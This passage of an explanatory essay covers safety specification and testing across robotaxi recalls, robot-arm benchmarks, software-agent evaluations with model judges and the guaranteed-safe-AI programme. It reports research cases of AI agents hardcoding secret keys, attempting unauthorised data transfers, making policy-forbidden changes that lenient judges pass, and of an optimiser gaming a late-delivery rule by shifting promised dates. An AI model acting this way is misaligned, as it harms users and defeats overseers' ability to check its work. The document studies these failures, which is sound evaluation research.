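The June recall report gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and in some cases the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A simulator can hide a recognition failure if it gives the driving software the exact position of every cone, as some tests of Autoware and Apollo did for other road users. Such a simulator could still reveal a mistake in priorities, but only if a test put another hazard beside the closed lane.

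The autumn incidents most likely involved a case that Waymo hadn't tested. Waymo knew about the hazard and had released software to deal with it, so the checks on that software evidently didn't cover the closures its cars encountered in October and November. It is not publicly known whether the simulator could have reproduced those closures.

### Police officers and ambulances

One of the November recalls followed a crash. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic told it to. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report from Austin that month, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, may describe the same collision, at 8 mph with no reported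 injuries.

Even the simplest specification, "any contact", labels this run unsafe. No rule was missing, so either the simulator had no officers who could disappear from view or nobody had tried this case. A rule about following the officer's instruction would still help, because it would also flag runs where the car moved too early and happened to hit nothing. As with the stop line at the crosswalk, the tester needs a variable that records the last instruction, because the officer may no longer be visible.

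On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. NHTSA calls this a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The problem extends beyond Waymo. That month, Amazon's Zoox recalled more than a hundred robotaxis after one failed to identify smoke and drove into an emergency scene, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

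NHTSA's letter doesn't define "functional insufficiency." In ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken down, the term covers both an incomplete specification and inadequate performance, so NHTSA's use of it doesn't tell us whether a rule was missing. Waymo's school bus recall shows that its driving software already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles. When a Waymo car blocks an ambulance, poor recognition or an untested case is therefore a more likely cause than a missing rule in the software. A car could also fail to notice smoke or flares because the simulator doesn't include them.

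### Rules that would have caught these events

The table gives one possible rule for each hazard and the variables a simulator would need to apply it. The numbers are invented.

| Hazard | Run is unsafe if | State variables |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | the car passes a stopped bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended | state of the lights and arm, positions of both vehicles, whether a barrier divides the road |
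| Floodwater | the car enters water deeper than 15 cm | water depth along each lane, speed of the current |
| Closed lane | any part of the car crosses the boundary of a closed lane | positions of cones and signs, boundary of the closure, positions of workers |
| Police officer | the car moves after an officer's stop signal and before a signal to go | officer's position and gesture, the car's view of the officer, last instruction |
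| Ambulance | an ambulance waits more than 10 seconds because the car is in its way | ambulance's position and route, free space around the car, length of the wait |

These rules would also produce false alarms. If an officer walked away without giving a signal to go, the fourth rule would require the car to wait forever. The third rule would penalise a car that a construction worker had waved into a closed lane.

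The rules can also conflict. Suppose a car is waiting for a school bus and an ambulance comes up behind it. Staying breaks the ambulance rule after 10 seconds, and passing the bus breaks the school bus rule. Waymo's software got a similar conflict wrong even without an ambulance there. The tester has to decide which rule takes priority, and five rules make ten pairs to check.

### Cruise: a safe response that dragged a pedestrian

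On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi was travelling at about 19 mph and had barely begun to slow when it hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

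Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, according to Cruise's November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, the software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

Many simulated tests could not have revealed the second part of this accident. BehaviorBench and the openpilot test both ended a run at the first collision, so they would never have reached the pullover. A filter based on fault might also have discarded the run, since another driver caused the first impact. A useful rule would forbid the car to move after contact with a person until somebody has confirmed that the person is clear of it. To apply the rule, the simulator must keep running after the impact and track where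 the person's body is, including under the car.

The recall report identifies staying put as the correct response, so Cruise had the right behaviour in mind. Its tests may never have included a pedestrian lying low in front of the car, or its simulator may have been unable to represent one, but the report doesn't establish which.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its first crash reports had left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Until Cruise corrected the reports, anyone using them to count crashes would have recorded only a pedestrian collision that another driver had started.

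### What regulators plan to require

According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles, along with its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Federal law requires such standards to be objective. A phrase like "respond appropriately to an emergency scene" probably wouldn't qualify, so the agency will have to make choices about distances and waiting times, like anyone who writes a safety specification. Axios' *Future of Mobility* reports that it isn't clear how NHTSA would punish a company whose cars obstruct emergency crews, although a human driver can be fined or jailed.

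Texas announced rules for robotaxis in June 2026, after the cars blocked emergency crews there. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will supervise their fleets more closely. Writing a plan doesn't by itself test how the cars behave.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has proposed something closer to a test. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in traffic around a fireworks display, where they blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people. A power cut in December 2025 had also stranded Waymo's cars. Lurie wants companies to prove four things before they deploy cars at scale, according to News Anyway:

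- They can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes.
- They can reroute cars during an emergency.
- They can share live data with city agencies.
- Their systems can withstand large surges in traffic and demand.

The last of these needs a different kind of simulation from most of those described so far. Dozens of stuck cars can close a district even if each one alone would only be a nuisance, and a simulator that tests one car at a time can't show that. Lurie has little legal power over the technology, so he sent his proposal to the state government.

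### Injury rates against lists of rules

There is a strong case for judging robotaxis mainly by how many people they hurt. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars have avoided hundreds of injury crashes, whereas the school bus fault led to no known collisions. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Writing a rule after every incident is also an endless task, because each rule in the table above describes something that had already gone wrong, and the next hazard will probably be different.

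The injury rate is a good reason to keep the cars on the road, but it is a poor way to find faults like these. A regulator who watched only that rate might never notice that cars were dragging people. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be 3 to 27 such collisions over Waymo's 271 million miles. If every one caused an injury, 27 collisions would lower Waymo's 82% advantage to about 79%, and 3 would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

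If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient waiting elsewhere dies, crash statistics don't count the death because no crash occurred. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down such cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

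An average over years of crash data also includes software that Waymo may already have replaced. The school bus fault reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025, but the company's crash data go back to 2020. Waymo calls those data a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether its software is ready.

Counting violations per encounter would expose such a fault much sooner. Suppose one release illegally passes 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses and the next passes 1 in 500. The injury rate per mile may not change, but the violation rate is 20 times higher. The same measure allows a fair comparison with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figure.

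An opinion article in Streetsblog suggests avoiding an endless list of hazards by requiring companies to show that a car recognises when it is outside its normal conditions, takes a safe default action, and lets an authorised person intervene. This requirement could cover hazards that nobody has thought of yet, but someone still has to decide which default action is safe. Cruise's car should have stayed still instead of pulling over, but in other situations a stationary car may block an ambulance.

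## Robots and software agents: separating harm from task failure

A robot can finish a task and cause harm on the way, or fail the task and harm nothing. Suppose someone tells a robot to put a hammer in a bin that already holds a glass. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, uses a similar example. Whether the run is safe depends on the hammer's path and what it touches, as well as on where it ends up. Testers can separate harm from task failure by recording two results for each run:

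| | No safety violation | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | *Safe success*: the hammer is in the bin and the glass is intact | *Unsafe success*: the hammer is in the bin and the glass is broken |
| Task not completed | *Safe failure*: the robot never picks up the hammer | *Unsafe failure*: the robot drops the hammer on someone's foot |

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, measured all four outcomes in simulated tabletop tasks with hazards such as hot pans and fragile objects. Here are the results for the strongest and weakest of four robot control programs:

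| Control program | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT completed 32% of its tasks and broke a safety rule in more than a third of those. It broke a rule in 49% of all runs, compared with 21% for the more capable OpenVLA-oft, so a robot that gets less done isn't necessarily less harmful.

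*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found violations in 38% to 56% of successful runs in simulated kitchens. Its rules covered excessive contact, disturbing nearby objects, losing a stable grip and contact between parts of the robot. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Lyu and colleagues because the two studies used different programs, tasks and rules.

### EAST: injecting faults into a simulated robot

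Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, tested whether robots stay safe when something goes wrong. They ran two control programs on a simulated two-armed robot in six tasks, including passing a block from one hand to the other, placing a container on a plate and opening a microwave. The programs were ACT, which works from camera images and the robot's joint positions, and RDT, which also takes a written instruction.

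To decide what counts as unsafe, Tian and colleagues collected 107 entries about hazards and failures from 15 papers. They kept the 81 that described either harm or a dangerous condition that a tester could check separately from task success. They grouped the unsafe behaviour into six categories:

- unsafe contact or collision
- failure to grasp or hold an object
- unsafe release or placement
- acting on the wrong object or confusing two objects' roles
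- acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- starting from unsafe conditions, or recovering unsafely

A seventh category covers dangerous contexts, such as obeying a harmful instruction. It contains 38 of the 81 entries, but EAST uses it as an extra label on a run rather than as a separate kind of failure.

Tian and colleagues then wrote eight faults that could provoke these behaviours:

| Part of the system | Faults |
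|---|---|
| Camera image | hide the target object |
| Written instruction | leave out the target, or swap the roles of two objects or arms |
| Scene | move or turn an object, or change its friction |
| Robot's commands | override the gripper, or delay one arm |
| Handover between arms | release the object before the other hand is ready |

Some faults apply only to certain tests. ACT takes no instruction that a tester could corrupt, and only the block task has a handover. That leaves 74 combinations of task, program and fault. Unlike adaptive stress testing, EAST chooses all its tests in advance.

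The safety specification is a set of conditions on the simulation state and on the record of the run so far. Two examples are

$$d_t \geq d_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_t \leq f_{\max}$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the robot and an object at time $t$, and $f_t$ is the force between them. Other conditions concern the order of events. Finishing the task does not cancel an earlier violation.

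### Validity, exposure and violation

Suppose the tester sets the robot to release the block too early, but the robot never picks it up. The robot hasn't broken a rule, but it hasn't faced the danger either. EAST therefore uses separate measures:

- *Test validity* is the share of attempted tests in which the fault demonstrably occurred and the records are complete enough to assess the run. It leaves out attempts that failed because of unrelated technical problems.
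- *Challenge exposure* is the share of valid tests in which the robot encountered the intended danger.
- *Safety violation* is the share of valid tests in which the robot broke a safety rule.

The table compares EAST with two other ways of choosing faults. One picks at random from the permitted faults, and the other always picks the first fault that applies.

| | EAST | Random choice | First applicable fault |
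|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 515 of 600 (86%) | 546 of 600 (91%) | 600 of 600 (100%) |
| Challenge exposure | 392 of 515 (76%) | 408 of 546 (75%) | 443 of 600 (74%) |
| Safety violation | 182 of 515 (35%) | 197 of 546 (36%) | 248 of 600 (41%) |
| Task completed unsafely | 82 of 515 (16%) | 93 of 546 (17%) | 106 of 600 (18%) |

In EAST's tests, 82 of the 182 violations (45%) happened in runs that completed the task, so an engineer who reviewed only failed tasks would have missed them.

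EAST obtained valid tests for 63 of the 74 combinations in each of five repetitions, compared with 53 to 59 for random choice and 12 for choosing the first applicable fault. Despite this wider coverage, it did not find more violations than random choice, and it produced fewer distinct patterns of unsafe behaviour (27 against 39).

The violation rate also depends on which tests are included in the total. EAST's 182 violations are 30% of attempted tests, 35% of valid tests and 46% of the tests in which the robot encountered the danger. As in the aircraft and ship tests, none of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary use. In a separate experiment, all 200 runs with an early release during the handover counted as violations. The early release is itself unsafe, so the control program may have had no chance to prevent the violation.

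Tian and colleagues also recorded no violations in 600 runs without a fault, but this doesn't show that the robot is safe without one. They count a run as a safety failure only if the robot encountered the intended danger, and these runs had no intended danger. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, which used the same family of simulator, ACT broke rules in about half of the runs where the scene itself contained hazards.

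### A misplaced container

In one run, EAST changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container" before passing it to RDT. The robot broke a safety rule by releasing the container in the wrong position, then completed the original task. Ten repeats with different random seeds gave the same result.

The rule counts a release as unsafe if the centres of the container and plate are more than 5 cm out of position horizontally or 3 cm vertically. Such a release could be dangerous if the container held boiling soup, but with an empty container it looks like an ordinary mistake that the robot corrected. The task check also seems to have kept the original goal, so a robot that obeyed the altered instruction would have failed it. Even a specification designed to separate harm from task failure can confuse the two when it treats misplacement as a sign of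 danger.

Tian and colleagues exclude harms that depend on physical quantities the simulator doesn't model, on long-term effects or on normative judgments. For example, EAST could not detect a burn if the simulator didn't model temperature, or a joint wearing out after months of rough handling. It also could not determine whether a robot should hand a knife to a child, even if every movement stayed within the distance and force limits.

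### Software agents: the final files or the transcript

A software agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, a command line or a messaging program. The state of its simulation consists of files, messages and database records. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 office tasks in an isolated computer environment, where other language models played colleagues and customers. Some of these characters tried to persuade the agent to do harm.

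Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked each run in two ways. A short program written for the task inspected the final state, for example to see whether the agent had deleted a protected file. GPT-4.1, a language model, read the transcript of the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had behaved unsafely. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*.

The judge often missed harm involving passwords and other credentials. In one task, an agent had to add a function that used an online service, and it wrote the secret access key into the code. A program can search the files for the key, but a judge reading a long transcript may notice only that the function works.

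Checking only the final state misses harm that an agent attempted but didn't complete. If an agent tries to send a confidential document to an unauthorised colleague and the upload fails, the files are unchanged and the rule labels the run safe, even though the transcript shows the attempt. A fixed rule also can't reliably judge what text means. In another task, an agent wrote a memo that recommended firing an employee and cited the effects of her maternity leave. A program can confirm that the memo exists, but not that its reasoning is discriminatory.

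The table shows the share of runs that each method labelled unsafe, excluding runs in which the judge decided the agent never reached the dangerous part of the task.

| Model | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the rule | Unsafe according to the rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 6% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 7% |

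These models are no longer current, but the results show how much the definition of "unsafe" matters. Of the seven models tested, o3-mini was the most dangerous according to the judge and the safest according to the rule, possibly because it often attempted harm without completing it. The matching figures for Claude Sonnet 4 hide disagreement on about 30% of its runs. The rule alone flagged 15%, so the judge alone must have flagged another 15%.

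Two experts checked the judge on a random sample of 100 GPT-4o runs. The judge's label differed from theirs in 39.1% of cases, or 24.7% excluding runs that the experts said never reached the danger. The judge mostly erred by being too lenient, labelling only 36% of the runs unsafe, while the experts labelled 72% unsafe. It often treated a tool error as the end of the task, although the agent had carried on and reached the dangerous part.

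### Forbidden changes that a judge approves

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 simulated conversations with customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's written policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it politely, and the judge passed the run. The benchmark's own check failed the run because the final database did not match the correct one.

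The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the database check in only 56.2% of conversations. Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. Im compared several judges with a simple rule that checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred.

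| Method | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the written policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

When the strongest judge was given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures. The simple rule did best, but it was certain to score perfectly on forbidden changes, because Im counted a forbidden change only when an unexpected database change had occurred, which is what the rule detects. The rule missed 25 conversations in which a change was appropriate but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. It also needs someone to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change.

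People also found the policy difficult to apply. The two annotators at first agreed in 65% of conversations on whether the agent had complied. After they narrowed the question to whether the final state complied, they agreed in 74%.

### Tests at the edge of a written policy

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generated tests for conditions in an agent's policy. For example, a bank's agent may change an account only if the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. The agent should make the change for a customer who gives two details, but ask for another detail from a customer who gives only one. These two customers are on opposite sides of the condition's *boundary*.

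AdaT² tests the agent without reading the policy. It holds 24 exploratory conversations with the agent and collects the conditions the agent mentions, such as the reason for refusing a request. It then writes tests based on those conditions and varies them, for example by leaving out a required detail. A judge decides whether the agent passed each test.

To check the tests, Lin and colleagues gave another language model access to the agent's instructions, tool code and reference documents. The model checked whether each test was valid and whether the test's expected behaviour appeared anywhere in that material. Lin and colleagues compared AdaT² with an earlier tool, AgentEval, on airline, banking, retail and telecom agents. The ranges cover these four agents.

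| Share of all generated tests | AdaT² | AgentEval |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with the expected behaviour stated | 63–83% | 48–68% |
| Valid, but expecting behaviour the policy never states | 3–12% | 22–36% |

An unstated boundary can still be sensible. An airline's agent may refuse to book a flight for a past date, even if its policy doesn't forbid it. But a test generator that checks for this refusal adds a requirement to the safety specification that nobody at the company wrote. If the agent fails the test, an engineer has to decide whether the agent or the requirement is wrong. Four of the eight false alarms from AgentEval's valid tests came from such requirements.

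AdaT² has a different weakness because it takes the expected behaviour from the agent's own replies. If the agent consistently misstates a rule, the tests will count the mistake as correct. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent follows its policy in most conversations. The method is therefore well suited to checking whether an update has changed the agent's behaviour. When Lin and colleagues altered eight rules for the airline agent and eight for the retail agent, one at a time, AdaT²'s tests detected all eight airline changes and four of the retail changes.

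Each tool covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the stated boundaries it tested. If the tests for a boundary include only requests that the agent should refuse, an agent that refuses everything will pass them all.

### When a judge replaces a fixed rule

Using a model as a judge lets testers define harms that are hard to express as conditions on files or positions, such as discrimination, manipulation or carelessness with private information. They can describe the harm in a sentence instead of listing every form it could take. But the boundary between safe and unsafe then depends partly on the model and its instructions, and the same run can receive different labels.

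*AURA-Eval* (2026) reports that three judges gave consistent answers in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases when asked the same question three times, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If a tester counts failures before and after a software update, a small difference between the counts could come from the judge rather than the update.

LLM judges can be accurate when the questions are concrete. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written specifications for their skills, GPT-5.5 as the judge agreed with people on about 96% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the judge disagreed on 3.3%. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that judges agreed strongly with people on questions such as whether an agent had read certain files. Judges had more trouble deciding whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log. They are also less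 reliable on subjective criteria, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model, but the judges can make the same mistakes. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), most pairs of judges agreed in more than 85% of cases. They agreed slightly less often, in about 81% to 85% of cases, with a fixed rule that detected dangerous tool calls. Some disagreements with the rule may involve harm that it cannot detect, so disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong.

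A judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a judge catches every case but also flags 4% of safe runs. In 10,000 runs, it will flag about 10 real failures and 400 safe runs. A search program that looks for runs similar to those already flagged will then mostly find more safe runs that the judge wrongly flags. If the harm leaves a trace in a file or database, a fixed rule can check the reported failures afterwards.

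An agent trained on a judge's verdicts can learn behavior that the judge wrongly approves. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs by agents operating phones. According to the paper, agents trained with lenient judges may appear successful while violating the task's constraints.

To guide its search, AdaT² gives each kind of test variation 1 point for a pass, 0.5 for an inconclusive verdict and 0 for a failure, because a failure could come from a bad test or a mistaken judge. This scoring also steers the search away from variations that expose real faults. Even so, a human expert reviewed the 15 failures among AdaT²'s valid tests of the original agents and found that 12 were real faults, 10 of which came from the varied tests.

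## Guaranteed safe AI: specifying harm for general systems

Someone testing a car, or a customer-service agent for an airline, can at least list the kinds of harm the job involves. Such a list is much harder to make for an AI system that can write software, send messages and spend money. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) still proposes building AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, including highly autonomous and general ones. The strength of such a guarantee depends on how well somebody has defined harm.

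### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world.
- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The world model takes the place of the simulator. A simulation test examines some of the possible runs, whereas a proof covers every run that the model allows. The guarantee can also be a probability:

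$$P_M(\text{the run meets } \varphi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $M$ is the world model, $\varphi$ is the specification and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable chance of a violation.

One kind of proof uses a *barrier function*, a number that cannot rise above zero if the system starts safely. Suppose software controls a fridge for insulin, which spoils in the heat, and the specification counts any temperature $T$ above 8 °C as unsafe. The function $B = T - 7$ proves that the fridge is safe if three conditions hold:

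1. $B \leq 0$ in every starting state.
2. $B > 0$ in every unsafe state.
3. If $B \leq 0$ now, then $B \leq 0$ at the next step, whatever the world model allows to happen.

The specification affects only the second condition. Insulin also spoils if it freezes, but this specification has no lower limit, so a controller that cools the fridge to −10 °C can have a valid proof of safety.

### From a fridge to a general account of harm

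Dalrymple and colleagues describe several levels of ambition for the specification, from narrow hand-written rules to a general account of harm. The fridge rule is at the narrow end. For an example near the other end, Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. If $H$ is the harmful outcome, one way to write this is

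$$P_M(H \mid \text{the AI acts}) - P_M(H \mid \text{the AI does nothing}) \leq \delta$$

To apply the formula, someone has to define $H$ and decide what counts as doing nothing. Suppose an AI plans insulin deliveries to hospitals, and $H$ is a shortage at any of them. If doing nothing means that no insulin leaves the warehouse, a shortage is almost certain and nearly any plan passes. If it means that human dispatchers carry on as before, with a 2% chance of a shortage each month, a $\delta$ of 0.1 percentage points limits the monthly chance under the AI's plan to 2.1%.

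Defining $H$ is harder because harm has to be expressed in the model's variables. A model of warehouses, lorries and orders contains no patients, so "no patient is harmed" can't be a rule in it, just as no rule about the ambulance was possible at the simulated crosswalk. The designer can add patients to the model or use a substitute, such as the share of orders that arrive late.

The list of harms also has to be complete enough. Late deliveries are one harm, but insulin can also spoil on the way, drivers can work dangerously long hours, and one region can get its supply at another's expense. The list is fairly short for a planner that handles only deliveries, but for a general assistant it would have to cover almost every way in which one person can harm another.

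Even a sensible rule can fail when a capable AI optimises against it. Suppose the rule allows at most 1% of orders to arrive after the promised date, and 30 of 1,000 orders are on course to be late. The AI can promise later dates for 25 of them, most likely those to remote hospitals. Only 5 orders (0.5%) then count as late, so the plan passes, although patients wait just as long. An AI that must satisfy the rule while pursuing another goal, such as low cost, may search for plans that exploit a gap in it, whereas the driving software in a simulation test usually has no incentive to exploit gaps in the tester's rule.

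### "How do you specify 'a car'?"

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) described part of this problem before the guaranteed safe AI proposal, which Seshia co-wrote. Formal verification needs a precise statement of what a system should do, but nobody has one for a program that distinguishes people from other objects. In a 2021 talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia asked how to specify "a car". Any definition in terms of pixels would have to cover every model, angle and kind of weather.

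Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. An emergency braking system can have the rule

$$\Box\,(\text{distance to any object} > \Delta)$$

which applies to the vehicle without defining what a car or a person looks like. The rule also helps to show which recognition errors matter. In tests of a braking system that used an image-recognition network, Seshia and colleagues judged one of the network's mistakes to be of no concern and another to be a real hazard.

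This works because distance is easy to measure and too little of it is a good sign of danger. The wording still matters. The 2016 paper applies the minimum distance only while the vehicle is moving, but the formula in the talk would also flag a pedestrian who walks up to a parked car. A general assistant may have no measurement as convenient as distance. If the concern is that it might manipulate someone, we still need to define manipulation, even if we look at the whole system instead of the language model.

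Seshia's second challenge is that formal verification mostly uses Boolean specifications, which a run either meets or violates, while machine learning uses quantitative ones, such as costs and rewards. Boolean specifications are easier to combine. If a fridge must stay above 2 °C and below 8 °C, it has to meet both requirements. Quantitative specifications are more flexible and can guide an optimiser, but combining them requires an exchange rate. For example, whoever writes a single cost function for a delivery planner has to decide how many pounds of fuel are worth one late order of insulin. Seshia recommends using both kinds of specification together, for example with signal temporal logic, but somebody still has to choose the exchange rate.

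### Objections and replies

A proof about a model guarantees nothing about the world if the model is wrong. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Designers can allow for what they don't know by including more behaviour in the model than is possible in reality, but the verifier may then report so many impossible failures that its results are useless.

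Defenders reply that the system can check the model during operation. Seshia and colleagues propose identifying the assumptions the proof depends on and monitoring them continuously. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that designers verify together. If the insulin fridge warms faster than the model allows, the monitor can switch to the backup. This is a good answer when the backup action, unlike Cruise's pullover, is safe and sensors can measure the relevant conditions.

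The more basic objection is that nobody knows how to specify harm in general. Defenders answer that narrow applications need only narrow specifications. An AI that balances an electricity grid has to keep frequencies and line loads within limits that engineers already use, and specifying those limits doesn't require a theory of harm. Narrow guarantees have also worked in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

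I find this reply convincing for grids and helicopters, but it doesn't cover the general-purpose systems that the proposal also hoped to make safe.

 

A narrow specification can stop a grid controller from causing a blackout, but it can't stop someone from using a general-purpose model to attack the grid.

In January 2026, Dalrymple told The Guardian that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. The next best option, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, was to limit the damage.

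### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been putting parts of the proposal into practice since mid-2024. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

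| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | ARIA announces funding for nine teams working on applications |
| November 2025 | It explains why it has cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI |
| By May 2026 | It drops a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifts its focus to cybersecurity |
| By December 2026 | It is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |

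The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the first of these steps. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains the second. General AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway, so ARIA moved the £18 million for that strand into tools for writing and checking proofs.

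The change of applications was a larger retreat from the original plan. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by securing software that attackers might target.

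ARIA's stated reasons are urgency and impact, but security software is also easier to specify. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall, whose specification could require that it let through only connections on an approved list. The firewall could meet that rule and still admit an attacker who had stolen an approved user's password. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes plans to test the verified software with *red teams*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Unlike a verifier, a red team doesn't have to take the specification as given, so it could find this kind of gap.

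Ammann expects specifications to need more human attention as AI takes over the work of finding proofs. If a computer can check every step of a proof, any serious mistakes that remain will mainly be in the specification and the assumptions. The programme therefore also funds research on how people can write and audit specifications, and on how those affected can help decide which risks are acceptable. In the delivery example, two plans might have the same 2% chance of a shortage, but one might put nearly all of that risk on a single rural hospital, and a proof can't settle which plan is fairer.

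### Learning a specification or deriving it from hazards

A program can help by learning the specification from examples. Seshia and colleagues recommend *specification mining*, which infers likely rules from recorded behaviour. People could also label recordings of the insulin fridge as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program could look for temperature limits that fit their labels.

The inferred limits depend on the recordings. If the fridge never froze in any of them, the program has no data from which to infer a lower limit. If the temperature always stayed between 3 and 5 °C, it might infer an upper limit of 5 °C and flag harmless runs. Seshia and colleagues mention a related weakness of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers people's goals from their actions. Its accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on the features the designer selects. People's labels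 can also conflict, as they did for the customer-service agents.

Hazard analysis starts from possible harms instead of examples. Engineers using *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, for instance, first list the losses they want to prevent. They then ask how each control action could lead to one. For the fridge's cooling, this might give:

| Way the action can be unsafe | Example | Possible rule |
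|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't cool when it should | The insulin gets too warm | Stay below 8 °C |
| It cools when it shouldn't | The insulin freezes | Stay above 2 °C |
| It cools too early or too late | Cooling starts long after a warm delivery arrives | Start cooling within five minutes |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The top shelf is still warm when cooling stops | Apply the limits to every shelf |

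The second question lets the engineers find the missing lower limit without ruining a batch of insulin. The last question also shows that the model needs a temperature for each shelf. But the analysis depends on the list of losses. If the engineers list only spoiled insulin, these questions won't lead them to consider a refrigerant leak that harms a pharmacist.

### Verus-SpecGym: can AI draft a specification?

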